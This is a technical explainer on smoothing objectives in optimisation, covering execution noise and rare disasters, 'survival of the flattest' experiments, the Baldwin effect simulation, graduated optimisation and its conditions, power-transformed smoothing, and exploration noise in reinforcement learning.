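The averaged score can be defended as the right objective for an agent that acts imprecisely. Suppose an agent aims at $x$ but its execution errs by Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$, so that it lands at $x + \sigma\varepsilon$. Its expected score is then exactly the smoothed objective, $f_\sigma(x)$, whereas $f(x)$ is the score of a perfect execution, which almost never happens. If $\sigma = 0.2$, aiming at the narrow peak in the one-dimensional example scores 4.47 on average and aiming at the wide hill scores 5.88, so the agent should aim at the hill. If the agent's actual error is 1, even the pit's centre is the right target, provided that only the average score matters.

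The defence fails if the designers chose $\sigma$ to make the landscape easier to climb and the agent's real error is different. The next table shows expected scores in the two-dimensional pit example for an agent that aims at the pit's centre, which smoothing with $\sigma = 1$ favours, and for one that aims at the safe hill.

| Real execution error | Aim at the pit's centre | Aim at the safe hill |
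|---|---|---|
| 0 | −80 | 12 |
| 0.1 | −30.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The centre is the better of these two targets only when the real error is above about 0.36. A more precise agent does worse when aiming at the centre, because it hits the pit more often. Upgrading a robot's motors without changing its target could therefore make a good plan fail badly.

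The kind of error matters as well as its size. An evolution strategy averages over changes to a network's weights, whereas a deployed robot's errors come from its motors, its sensors and the ground. Engineers also often use the method to find one good policy, then deploy the unperturbed centre and discard the perturbed copies whose average reward the training maximised. The first row of the table applies in that case, because the deployed weights have no noise.

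Even if the noise matches the real error exactly, the average doesn't show how the scores are spread. With a real error of 1, an agent that aims at the pit's centre scores below zero in about 1.6% of attempts, and below −50 in about one attempt in 280. A hill of height 18 with no pit would have the same average of 9.0. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two, which is correct if −100 accounts for everything bad about the pit.

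The penalty for a pit will often be wrong, because designers choose penalties by judgement and have the least experience with rare disasters. In this example, the safe hill becomes the better choice once the pit is more than about 404 deep. If the pit should be 500 deep and the designers wrote 100, the averaged score will be higher for the wrong hill. This is a specification gap, and averaging makes it hard to notice because the pit takes only one point off the score the designers see.

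A disaster may also stop the agent from acting again. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one negative score is about 80%. If the first such landing destroys the robot, all its remaining attempts are lost too, and a score for a single attempt doesn't include that loss. Designers can guard against this by limiting the probability of a bad outcome as well as maximising the average, but they need enough samples to see the bad outcome. In the two-dimensional example, a batch of 30 has about a 61% chance of containing no negative score.

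### Survival of the flattest

In biological evolution, the perturbed copies are actual offspring, which carry mutations and make up the next generation. A lineage's success therefore depends on the average fitness across the neighbourhood of its genotype, with the mutation rate playing the role of $\sigma$.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain the effect with two asexual strains. In strain A, one mutation in ten is harmless and the rest are lethal. In strain B, one in five is harmless. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's, so B grows about 10% faster. If nearly every offspring carries one, B grows twice as fast. At that mutation rate, B outgrows A even if A copies itself 1.5 times as fast.

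They also describe an experiment with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. The researchers let forty strains evolve for 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in their mutation rate. They then chose the twelve pairs with the largest differences in copying speed and made the strains in each pair compete. Without mutations, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two. It won every competition at low mutation rates but lost every one at high rates and died out.

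Biologists call this outcome "survival of the flattest" because the slower strains occupied lower but flatter peaks. Mean fitness, the average over a strain and its mutants, predicted the mutation rate at which the winner would change, while the copying speed of the best individual did not. The result closely matches the two-peak example. However, the researchers had selected these twelve pairs for their large differences, so the fact that all twelve reversed does not show how common such reversals are.

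In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas repeated the competitions with the same twelve pairs, each with one member evolved at 0.5 mutations per genome and the other at 2. They confirmed that slower strains can win at high mutation rates. But the switch point depended on a set of random priorities, held fixed in the first experiment, that determines when each organism first gets processor time. When they drew new priorities for every run, the average switch point rose from about 1.4 to about 2.0 mutations per genome, though one pair showed no clear pattern. They doubt that the viruses they hoped to learn about meet the conditions for the effect, because those viruses usually have around one mutation per genome or fewer.

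### Searching nearby instead of averaging

Averaging flattens a spike because it counts every miss. Near a spike, an agent that can try several nearby options and keep the one that works will score much higher than the average. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used this difference to show how learning during an organism's life could help evolution find a solution with no slope leading to it.

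Their simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and a gene for each. Each gene makes its connection present, absent or undecided. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) complete networks is any use. During its life, an organism tries random settings for its undecided connections and stops if it finds the good network. It passes on its original genes, so its offspring do not inherit what it learned.

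Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, give the scoring formula. An organism born with the right network has a fitness of 20. One that finds it after $g$ of its 1,000 trials has a fitness of

$$1 + 19 \times \frac{1000 - g}{1000}$$

and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. The expected fitness of a genotype with no wrong connections follows from this formula. The middle column of the table shows what it would be if the organism made one random guess and lived with the result.

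| Undecided connections | Average over single guesses | With up to 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

Search widens the spike into a hill without lowering its top or changing which genotype is best. The hill does not cover the whole landscape, because an organism with even one connection fixed wrongly can never succeed, however long it searches. In the original simulation, a quarter of the genes started out wrong, a quarter right and half undecided, so only about three of the first thousand organisms had a chance.

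The organism also has to recognise the good network when it finds it, as Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote. So an engineer can use the method only if the agent can test options safely before committing to one, which rules out a robot that can discover a pit only by falling into it.

The hill is nearly flat at the top, since an organism with one undecided connection scores only 0.04 points less than a perfect one. Selection therefore only weakly favours fixing the last undecided connections, and many genes stayed undecided in Hinton and Nowlan's run. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the run showed only that evolution favours learning, not that learned behaviour becomes innate. They repeated the simulation many times and followed each run until the perfect genotype had taken over or could no longer do so. It took over in 16.7% of runs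 with learning. Extrapolating from easier starting conditions, they estimate that it would take over in about one in ten million runs without learning.

They also found that 1,000 trials was more than ideal. With very few trials, most organisms near the spike still fail and the hill disappears. With very many, organisms with several undecided connections do almost as well as perfect ones. The perfect genotype was most likely to take over with about $2^{0.4 \times 20} = 256$ trials. The number of trials therefore has a trade-off like that of smoothing width, except that too much smoothing here weakens the pull towards the right answer without moving the answer itself.

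Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. Santos and colleagues show that this depends on the starting point. When half of the genes were right at the start and none were undecided, the perfect genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs without any learning. They also note that a population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each can test up to a million networks per generation, which is about the number of possible networks. By their estimate, a population without learning could do as well by testing about 100,000 genotypes per generation, so adding one organism helped about as much as adding ten learning trials.

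## Graduated optimisation: smoothing heavily, then less and less

Graduated optimisation climbs a heavily smoothed objective first, then repeatedly reduces the smoothing and continues from the point it has reached. Heavy smoothing gives the optimiser a slope to follow even when it starts far from the highest point, but may put that point in the wrong place. Light smoothing leaves the highest point almost where it was, but also leaves most of the small peaks. By the end the smoothing gap is tiny, so fidelity depends on whether the path has led to the right peak.

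### The algorithm

Hazan and colleagues turned this idea into an exact procedure, using ball averages of width $\delta$:

1. Pick a random starting point in the search region. Set $\delta$ to half the region's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its points.
2. Climb $\hat f_\delta$ with sampled slopes, but stay within $1.5\delta$ of the starting point. If a step leaves that ball, move to the nearest allowed point.
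3. Average the points visited in the second half of the climb, which cancels some of the sampling noise.
4. Halve $\delta$ and repeat from step 2, with the averaged point as the new start. Stop when the remaining smoothing gap is small enough.

Suppose the slope $L$ of the written objective never exceeds 1, the region is 10 across, and an error of 0.01 is acceptable. The algorithm then goes through 11 widths, from 5 down to about 0.005. At the last width, smoothing loses at most $2\delta L$, which is about 0.01.

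(The proof assumes that the first ball covers the whole region. A random start near the edge can break that assumption, but a start at the region's centre cannot.)

### Two conditions on the landscape

The algorithm comes with a guarantee if the landscape meets two conditions. Write $x^*_\delta$ for the highest point of $\hat f_\delta$.

The *centering condition* limits how far the highest point moves when the width halves:

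$$\|x^*_\delta - x^*_{\delta/2}\| \le \frac{\delta}{2}$$

The *curvature condition* requires the smoothed objective to curve downwards at least as strongly as a fixed parabola everywhere within $3\delta$ of its highest point. For any two points $x$ and $y$ in that ball,

$$\hat f_\delta(y) \le \hat f_\delta(x) + \nabla \hat f_\delta(x)\cdot(y-x) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|y-x\|^2$$

The same curvature constant $\kappa > 0$ has to work at every width. Hazan and colleagues call a function that meets both conditions "σ-nice", where $\sigma$ is their symbol for this constant, not the width of Gaussian noise.

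The number 1.5 in the algorithm follows from the conditions together. The climb at width $\delta$ stops once its height is within $\kappa\delta^2/32$ of the top's. Because the surface curves strongly, a point that high lies within $\delta/4$ of the top. Halving the width then moves the top by at most $\delta/2$, so the new top is at most $3\delta/4$ away, or 1.5 times the new width. Every point in the new search ball is therefore within three times the new width of the new top, where the curvature condition rules out any other peak. Each stage is thus an easy climb up a single hill, ending close enough to the top to make the next stage easy too.

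The conditions are demanding. At the starting width, a ball of radius $3\delta$ around any point covers the whole region, so the heavily smoothed objective must be one hill with no other peaks. The centering condition lets the optimum move by at most $\delta/2$, then $\delta/4$, then $\delta/8$, and so on, for a total of at most $\delta$. So at every width, the best choice under the written objective must lie within $\delta$ of the best choice under the smoothed one.

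Hazan and colleagues ask whether a weaker property would be enough. The curvature condition, at least, is stricter than necessary. The function $f(x) = -|x|$ has one peak and slopes up to it from everywhere, so any hill-climbing method would find the peak. But the function fails the condition because its ball average is still a straight line beyond a distance $\delta$ from the peak, and so has no curvature there.

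### How many steps it takes

If the landscape meets both conditions, Hazan and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score with whatever probability below 1 the user chooses. For a fixed curvature constant, the number of steps is

- $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ if the algorithm can measure slopes
- $\tilde O(d^2/\varepsilon^4)$ if it can measure only scores

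The tilde means the formulas leave out logarithmic factors. Halving the acceptable error takes about 4 times as many steps with slopes and 16 times as many with scores. Both counts also grow as $1/\kappa^2$, so a gently curved peak takes longer.

The last stage takes most of the time. When the optimiser can use slopes, the number of steps in a stage grows as $1/\delta^2$, so each stage takes four times as long as the one before and the last takes about three-quarters of the total. When it has only scores, the estimates also become noisier as $\delta$ shrinks, and each stage takes 16 times as long as the one before.

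The constants in these formulas are large. In the example above, with $\kappa = 0.1$, the formula for the first stage alone gives more than a million steps. That is a worst-case upper limit, so it is a poor guide to how the algorithm performs on an ordinary problem.

### A small neural network

Hazan and colleagues tried the algorithm on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. They shrank the images from 28×28 to 10×10 pixels and used a single hidden layer of 30 units, giving about 3,300 parameters. The written objective, framed as something to maximise, is the negative squared error.

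Ordinary training, on batches of 100 images at a time, often stalled at a high error even with the best step-size rule they could find. They plotted the landscape around the stalled networks in two directions, along the gradient and towards the best network they knew of. Typically the stalled network was on a narrow ridge, creeping along it. With $\delta = 3$ the ridge was still there, but the slope leaned slightly towards the better network. With $\delta = 7$ the ridge had gone and the slope led towards the better network. (In 3,300 dimensions, a perturbation of length 7 changes each parameter by only about 0.12.)

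They then continued from the point ordinary training had reached after 50,000 steps, using a fixed smoothing width of 1, 3, 5 or 7. The wider the smoothing, the faster the network escaped, in sharp leaps that the researchers attribute to moves from one ridge to another. But the wide settings levelled off at a higher error than the narrow ones, because their smoothing gap was larger. The full graduated schedule, starting at $\delta = 7$, improved quickly and ended with a much lower error than ordinary training.

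The method is meant to resolve this trade-off, and it did so here. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one small network, with no report of repeated runs. The plots also cover only two directions out of thousands, so they don't establish that the network's landscape meets the two conditions.

### A path that ends on the wrong hill

Graduated optimisation fails on the landscape from the previous section, which has a peak of height 10 and width 0.1 at $x = 0$ and a hill of height 6 and width 1 at $x = 4$. The table shows the path under Gaussian averaging, starting at $\sigma = 4$.

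| $\sigma$ | Position of the path | Smoothed height there | Smoothed height of the narrow peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.56 | 1.6 | no separate peak |
| 2 | 3.86 | 2.8 | no separate peak |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.125 | 4.00 | 5.95 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 6 | 10 |

At first the smoothed landscape has only one peak, close to the wide hill, because that hill has six times the volume of the narrow peak. As the smoothing is reduced, the narrow peak appears as a separate local optimum at a smoothing width of about 1.05 and becomes the highest point at about 0.135. By then the climber is at the top of the wide hill, where every small step leads down, so it finishes with a score of 6 instead of 10.

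The centering condition fails here. With ball averages, the highest point is at $x = 4$ when $\delta = 0.25$ and at $x = 0$ when $\delta = 0.125$. The condition allows it to move by 0.125, but it moves by 4. (The curvature condition fails too, at large widths, because the sides of a bell-shaped hill flatten out. That does no harm in this example, since the climber finds the hill anyway.)

Reducing the width more gradually would not help. The top of the wide hill is a local optimum at every width, so a slower schedule only follows it more accurately. Restarting from other points would not help either if every run begins with a width above about 1.05, because all the runs then climb the same single peak. An ordinary climb without smoothing can do better, since it ends on the high peak if it starts anywhere to the left of about $x = 0.43$.

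### What holds without the conditions

Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022) object in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization* that only a small share of the functions people want to optimise meet the two conditions, and that it is hard to check whether a given function does. Other researchers have looked for results that apply more widely.

Li, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization*, prove that the global optima of the smoothed objectives approach those of the written objective as the width shrinks to zero. Their result needs neither condition and allows non-Gaussian noise. It holds in the two-peak example, where the smoothed optimum is at $x = 0$ for every width below 0.135. But the result concerns the highest point at each width, which a climber already on another hill doesn't find. The theorem also gives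 no rate, so an engineer can't use it to work out how narrow the smoothing has to become.

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, analyse the path the optimiser follows as the smoothing is reduced. They say that the method generally does not find the global optimum, though in practice it often finds a better local one than ordinary gradient methods do. They prove a limit on how bad the end point can be. This limit depends on the problem's *optimization complexity*, a quantity they define and can calculate exactly for some functions, such as sums of bell-shaped bumps. Hazan and colleagues point out that the limit never shrinks to zero, and that Mobahi and Fisher assume someone can compute and optimise the smoothed objectives. The two-peak landscape is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, so a valid limit for it has to allow an end point of 6.

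Another option is to change the kind of smoothing. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) notes that there are infinitely many easy functions to start from and infinitely many routes back to the original, and that the quality of the result depends critically on both choices. It recommends heat flow (equivalent to Gaussian averaging) and cites a proof by Mobahi and Fisher that this choice is optimal. But the path in the table already uses Gaussian averaging, so even an optimal route can end in the wrong place.

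The method has stronger guarantees if the landscape is one smooth hill with ripples. A fixed smoothing width leaves the climber about a wavelength from the top, but Tran and colleagues also prove that the climber can reach the top if the height of the ripples falls as the square of the distance to it. The width then has to shrink as the climber approaches, and the remaining distance falls by a constant factor per step. To keep the number of evaluations manageable for wide averages, they average along $d$ perpendicular lines separately, with a handful of evaluations per line, instead of sampling in all $d$ dimensions at once.

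### Changing the width at every step

The nested loops are slow, because the optimiser has to finish a whole climb before each reduction in width. Iwakiri and colleagues merged the loops. Their method takes one step uphill on $f_\sigma$, reduces $\sigma$ slightly, and repeats. One version multiplies $\sigma$ by a fixed factor such as 0.999 each time. The other treats $\sigma$ as one more number to optimise and follows the slope of the smoothed height with respect to it, which the heat equation supplies:

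$$\frac{\partial f_\sigma(x)}{\partial \sigma} = \sigma\,\Delta f_\sigma(x)$$

Near the top of a sharp peak, the surface curves steeply downwards, so smoothing less raises the score and the method reduces $\sigma$ quickly.

Optimising the position and the width together makes sense because averaging never raises the maximum. Unless $f$ is constant, the highest smoothed score over all positions and widths therefore occurs at $\sigma = 0$, at the best choice under the written objective. But a local climber may not get there. In the two-peak example, the point $x = 4$, $\sigma = 0$ is a local optimum of the joint problem, so a run that starts wide and keeps up with the shrinking width still ends at 6.

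If the smoothing shrinks at a suitable rate, the method provably reaches a point where the slope of $f$ is below $\varepsilon$ in $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ steps, the same order as ordinary gradient ascent, or in $O(d/\varepsilon^2)$ steps if it can measure only scores. This doesn't limit how far the score falls short of the best possible, because the slope is also zero at the top of a minor peak.

Iwakiri and colleagues compared the methods on attacks against an image classifier, where the goal is to find a small change to a picture that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. They gave each method 10,000 steps for each of 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. The methods could use only the classifier's output.

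| Method | Successful attacks | Average steps to first success | Average size of change, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated, nested loops | 65% | 6,789 | 0.249 |
| Graduated, single loop, fixed factor | 93% | 4,979 | 0.246 |
| Graduated, single loop, width follows slope | 92% | 4,436 | 0.150 |
| Fixed width, ZOSGD | 88% | 835 | 0.076 |
| Fixed width, ZOAdaMM | 85% | 3,335 | 0.050 |

The single-loop versions clearly improved on the nested loops. They had a smaller advantage over fixed, narrow smoothing, succeeding on a few more images but taking longer and changing the pictures more. Iwakiri and colleagues' explanation is that on difficult images the fixed-width methods stay near the unaltered picture, which is a local optimum. The last two columns are not quite a fair comparison, because they leave out each method's failures, and the images that only the graduated methods solved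 may need larger changes.

### Raising the objective to a power first

Xu (2024), in *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing*, keeps the width fixed and changes the heights instead. The method raises the written objective to a power $N$, then averages:

$$F_N(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x + \sigma\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

Raising a non-negative objective to a power $N$ keeps the ranking of all choices but stretches the differences at the top. A bell-shaped peak of height $h$ and width $s$ becomes one with height $h^N$ and width $s/\sqrt N$. In the two-peak example, the height of the narrow peak relative to the wide hill therefore grows by a factor of 10/6 each time $N$ increases by one. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed heights are as follows.

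| Power $N$ | Narrow peak | Wide hill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 5.37 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 115 | 163 |
| 4 | 995 | 916 |
| 5 | 8,909 | 5,184 |

At power 3 the wide hill is still higher after smoothing, but at power 4 the smoothed optimum is at the narrow peak, where the written objective is also highest.

Xu proves that this works whenever the written objective is continuous and has a single best point, and the search region is bounded. For any smoothing width and any small distance, there is a power above which every local optimum of the smoothed objective lies within that distance of the best point in each coordinate. If the objective can be negative, $e^{Nf}$ can replace $f^N$. The exponential also avoids a problem with powers, which is that adding a constant to every score changes how strongly they stretch the differences.

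The power that moves the optimum may be much too low to remove the other peaks. In the example, the wide hill remains a local optimum until the power reaches 57, so at any lower power a climber that starts there stays there. Even at 57, the slope leads away from the hill only if the average is computed exactly. An optimiser at $x = 4$ that estimates the slope from random samples would need some of them to land near $x = 0$, eight standard deviations away. Fewer than one sample in a hundred trillion lands within 0.1 of that point, so in practice the optimiser would never detect the high peak.

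The transformed average also no longer equals the expected score of an agent that misses its target. $F_N$ is an expected power of the score, which rewards gambling on rare high scores. With a real error of 0.5, aiming at the narrow peak yields 1.96 on average and aiming at the hill yields 5.37, yet with power 4 the method chooses the narrow peak. That choice is correct if the agent will deploy the exact point it found. But if the narrow peak exists only because the designers made a mistake in the written objective, a higher power makes the optimiser more likely to choose it.

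In Xu's tests, the exponential version did well on the two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a long curved ridge that optimisers find hard to follow. The highest possible score is 0, at (1, 1). The exponential version averaged −0.18, compared with −2.4 for a graduated method with nested loops and −88 and −137 for the two single-loop versions. Xu chose the settings for every method by trial, so these results show each method's performance after tuning.

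### Other transforms, and many dimensions

Tuning is the weak point, and Jang, Cho and colleagues (2026) set out to fix it in *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization*. In a one-dimensional test, the exponential method was accurate only within a narrow range of amplification. They allow other ways of stretching the scores and other kinds of noise, including *heavy-tailed* noise, which occasionally produces a very large perturbation. Their transform $g(\theta, y)$ must increase with the score $y$ and be *ratio-monotone*, meaning that for any two positive scores $a > b$, the ratio $g(\theta, a)/g(\theta, b)$ must grow as the amplification $\theta$ grows. Powers and exponentials both qualify.

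Their main theorem resembles Xu's. Within any bounded region, if $\theta$ is large enough, the slope of the smoothed objective points towards the best choice in every coordinate that is not already close to it. This rules out false peaks, and the width never has to shrink.

Jang and colleagues assume that the ratio increases, but their proof requires it to grow without limit, and an increasing ratio can level off. In one of their own examples, $\log(1 + e^{\theta y})$, the ratio never exceeds $a/b$. The slope of this transform always lies between $\theta/2$ and $\theta$, so on the two-peak landscape with $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed height above the background is at most about $1.97\theta$ at the narrow peak and at least $2.68\theta$ at the wide hill. The wide hill therefore stays higher however large $\theta$ is. The proof does work for powers and exponentials.

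Jang and colleagues give their method's complexity as $O(d^2/\varepsilon^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ limits the squared slope of the transformed, smoothed objective. They list Xu's as $O(d^4/\varepsilon^2)$, although Xu claims $O(d^2\sigma^4/\varepsilon^2)$ in the 2024 version. But $d^2$ greatly understates how the complexity grows with the number of dimensions, because the full formula also contains the sixth power of $g(\theta, f(x^*))$, the transformed height of the best choice, and the required $\theta$ depends on $d$. In the proof, the amplification has to outweigh a product of $d$ small factors, most of which are probabilities that the noise puts a given coordinate near its best value. With an exponential transform, the $\theta$ that the proof requires grows in proportion to $d$, so the transformed height grows exponentially with $d$. Dividing the objective by a huge constant would reduce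 that height, but it would also flatten every slope, so $\varepsilon$ would have to shrink to match.

The problem also appears in the two-peak example, so it is not just an artefact of the proof. If both peaks keep their widths in every direction and $\sigma$ stays at 0.5, the power needed to make the narrow peak the highest point rises from 4 in one dimension to 45 in ten and about 2,250 in five hundred. The number $10^{2250}$ is far too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Xu avoids the overflow by using ratios of scores, but no practical number of samples would hit the peak.

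Jang and colleagues tested their method in 500 dimensions on three standard functions, measuring how close each optimiser came to the known best point. Their full method had the smallest squared error on all three, though on Griewank's function it practically tied with ZOAdaMM, at 0.23 against 0.24. Much of its advantage comes from reducing noise in the slope estimates by subtracting from each sample's score a baseline computed from the other samples. Without the baseline, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.49 on Ackley's function and from 0.02 to 0.13 on Rosenbrock's, and fixed-width smoothing with ZOSGD did better on both. Ackley's and Griewank's functions are broad hills covered in ripples, and Rosenbrock's is a curved ridge. None has its best point on a narrow peak away from a larger hill, the case where the required amplification grows so quickly.

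## Exploration noise as smoothing, and its cost in fidelity

Many reinforcement learning algorithms smooth the landscape as a side effect of *exploration*. Their policies act partly at random while they learn, because an agent that never varies its actions can't discover that a different action would have earned more. A common way to explore is to let the network output an intended action and then add Gaussian noise to it. The algorithm then optimises an average over nearby actions.

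### How action noise averages the score

Take a single decision where the action is one number $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the expected reward for it. The policy intends the action $\mu$ but takes $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. Its expected reward is

$$Q_\sigma(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

This is the Gaussian average from before, taken over actions instead of parameters. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, tries an action, receives a reward $r$, and changes $\mu$ in proportion to $r\varepsilon/\sigma$. The average of $r\varepsilon/\sigma$ is exactly the slope of $Q_\sigma$, by the same formula that evolution strategies use, which needs only function values. The algorithm therefore climbs the smoothed function $Q_\sigma$, even if its designer specified only $Q$.

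*Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) extends this to tasks with many steps. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The *smoothed action value* is the average of $Q^\pi(s, \cdot)$ over a bell curve centred on the intended action. Because the agent's later actions are noisy too, $Q^\pi$ already averages over their noise.

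Nachum and colleagues say an advantage of this smoothing is that it can only remove local optima, never add them. That is true if the action is a single number. When it has two or more dimensions, averaging can wear away a thin ridge that leads from a low hill up to a higher one, making the low hill a new local optimum.

Action noise and parameter noise average the reward over different perturbations. An evolution strategy perturbs the network's parameters once and keeps the perturbation for a whole attempt. Action noise changes at every step, and the policy sees the result before it acts again. If noise tips a robot to the left, the policy can correct the tilt with its next action. Smoothing with action noise therefore favours policies that recover well from small disturbances.

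### Rewards for randomness

Algorithms often add an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for acting unpredictably. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and a weight $\alpha$ scales the bonus. The bonus also encourages exploration, but it doesn't average $Q$ over nearby actions.

For Gaussian noise, the entropy depends only on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is fixed and every attempt lasts equally long, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's score and changes nothing. It matters if the algorithm learns $\sigma$ as well. Near a peak of the form $-\frac{c}{2}(a-a^*)^2$, noise costs $c\sigma^2/2$ on average and the bonus pays $\alpha\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so the best width is

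$$\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha/c}$$

Without the bonus, the best noise width at the peak would be zero, leaving no noise to smooth the landscape. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the best width is 0.1 on a peak with curvature 1 and 0.01 on one with curvature 100.

If the policy can be any distribution over actions, the best one for a single decision under the entropy bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$. The most probable action is still the one with the highest $Q$, so deploying only that action loses no reward. Over several steps, the bonus can change the decision. Suppose one route leads to a single action worth 1, and another leads to ten actions worth 0.9 each. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the second route counts as $0.9 + 0.1\ln 10 \approx 1.13$, so the agent prefers it. Once the agent stops randomising, it gets 0.9 on that route instead of the 1 available on the other.

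### Chaotic dynamics

Noise is most useful where the objective as written has no useful slope. Wang and colleagues study *chaotic* systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Their standard example is a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end. Over $t$ steps, a small initial distance between two runs grows by a factor of roughly $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*. Discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards as $\gamma^t$. When $\lambda > -\log\gamma$, the differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so a slight change to the policy can greatly change its total reward.

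With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.01, at which small differences double every 69 steps. If $\lambda = 0.1$, they double every 7 steps. Wang and colleagues' theorem still limits how much the total reward can change, but the limit is proportional to the size of the policy change raised to the power 0.1, so making the policy change 1,000 times smaller only halves the limit.

The theorem allows a landscape to be this rough but doesn't prove that any particular landscape is. In a simulation with a finite number of smooth steps, a gradient exists but isn't informative. After 1,000 steps with $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula multiplies an initial difference by about $10^{39}$, even after discounting. Real differences stop growing once they reach the size of the system, so the landscape oscillates wildly instead of rising that steeply.

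Averaging over actions restores a usable slope. If $|Q|$ never exceeds $C$, the slope of $Q_\sigma$ is at most about $0.8C/\sigma$, however chaotic the system. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) derives similar bounds for Gaussian policies. The bound on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters shrinks as $1/\sigma$, and the bound on its curvature shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$, so more noise makes longer steps safe.

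The optimiser also has to measure that slope. Suh and colleagues found that as attempts with a double pendulum got longer, estimates built from the simulator's own slopes became noisier than estimates built from scores. They also compared the estimators on practical tasks:

- A program pushed a block into another one to move it to a target. With a soft contact spring (stiffness 10) slopes worked better, and with a stiff one (1,000) scores did.
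- In a task with friction, the slope-based optimiser improved faster at first, then got rapidly worse because its gradient didn't register the drop where the object slides off a box.
- A 21-parameter policy for a paddle had to bounce balls to a target. The slope-based version still missed many balls after training, while the score-based version succeeded.

All the estimators in these tests worked with noise. At jumps and near-jumps, the choice of estimator determined both which local optimum training reached and how quickly.

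### Running diffusion backwards

For most control tasks, engineers want a policy without noise, and Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing becomes a problem when the noise has to be removed. Adding noise smooths the landscape in the same way that heat spreads, so reducing the noise to zero corresponds to running the heat equation backwards in time. That problem is *ill-posed*, meaning that its solution may not exist or may change enormously after a tiny change in the data.

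The ripple formula from earlier shows why. Undoing the averaging multiplies a ripple of frequency $k$ by $e^{k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, that factor is about 90 for $k = 30$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ for $k = 100$. At the higher frequency, an error of $10^{-20}$ in the smoothed landscape becomes a ripple about 50 high. Wang and colleagues prove that for any smoothed landscape there is another one, as close to it as anyone likes, that no original landscape could have produced. Their example adds a tiny bump with a sharp corner, which diffusion would have rounded off. (They print the backward equation with a sign that makes it stable, but the argument needs the ordinary heat equation.)

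A training run, however, measures the sharper landscape directly, by reducing $\sigma$ and trying policies again, rather than reconstructing it from the smoothed one. So the theorem doesn't prove that reducing the noise must fail, but it does show that scores under heavy noise contain almost no information about the fine detail. If the landscape is rough, many small peaks appear as the noise falls, and slight differences between runs can determine which peak each one ends on. In the extreme case of a continuous function with no derivative at any point, every interval contains a local optimum.

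Wang and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for an algorithm that learns $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ together. A policy with some noise left is never a strict local optimum, because some other nearby combination of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ is always at least as good. This holds for one situation $s$, with $Q^\pi$ treated as fixed. In a full task, $Q^\pi$ changes when the later noise changes, and improvements in different situations can cancel out, so training is not guaranteed to reach a good noiseless policy.

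### The uncertainty principle

Wang and colleagues then use the *uncertainty principle*, a theorem about waves that is best known from quantum physics, to argue that smoothing always has a price. Let $\phi$ be the bell curve or any other weighting used for the average, scaled so that $\int|\phi|^2 = 1$, and let $\hat\phi(\xi)$ be the amount of each frequency $\xi$ it contains. Then, in $d$ dimensions,

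$$\left(\int |x|^2|\phi(x)|^2dx\right)\left(\int |\xi|^2|\hat\phi(\xi)|^2d\xi\right) \ge \frac{d^2}{16\pi^2}$$

The first factor is small if the average uses only nearby points, which keeps the smoothed objective close to the original. The second is small if the average removes all but the lowest frequencies, which makes the result smooth. No weighting can make both arbitrarily small at once. The Gaussian reaches the limit, so halving its width doubles the range of frequencies it lets through.

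The inequality doesn't contain the reward, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether smoothing will move the best action, or how much reward would be lost if it did. It holds both for the hill with the cosine ripple, where averaging left the best choice in place, and for the tall narrow peak, where averaging made a wide hill score higher.

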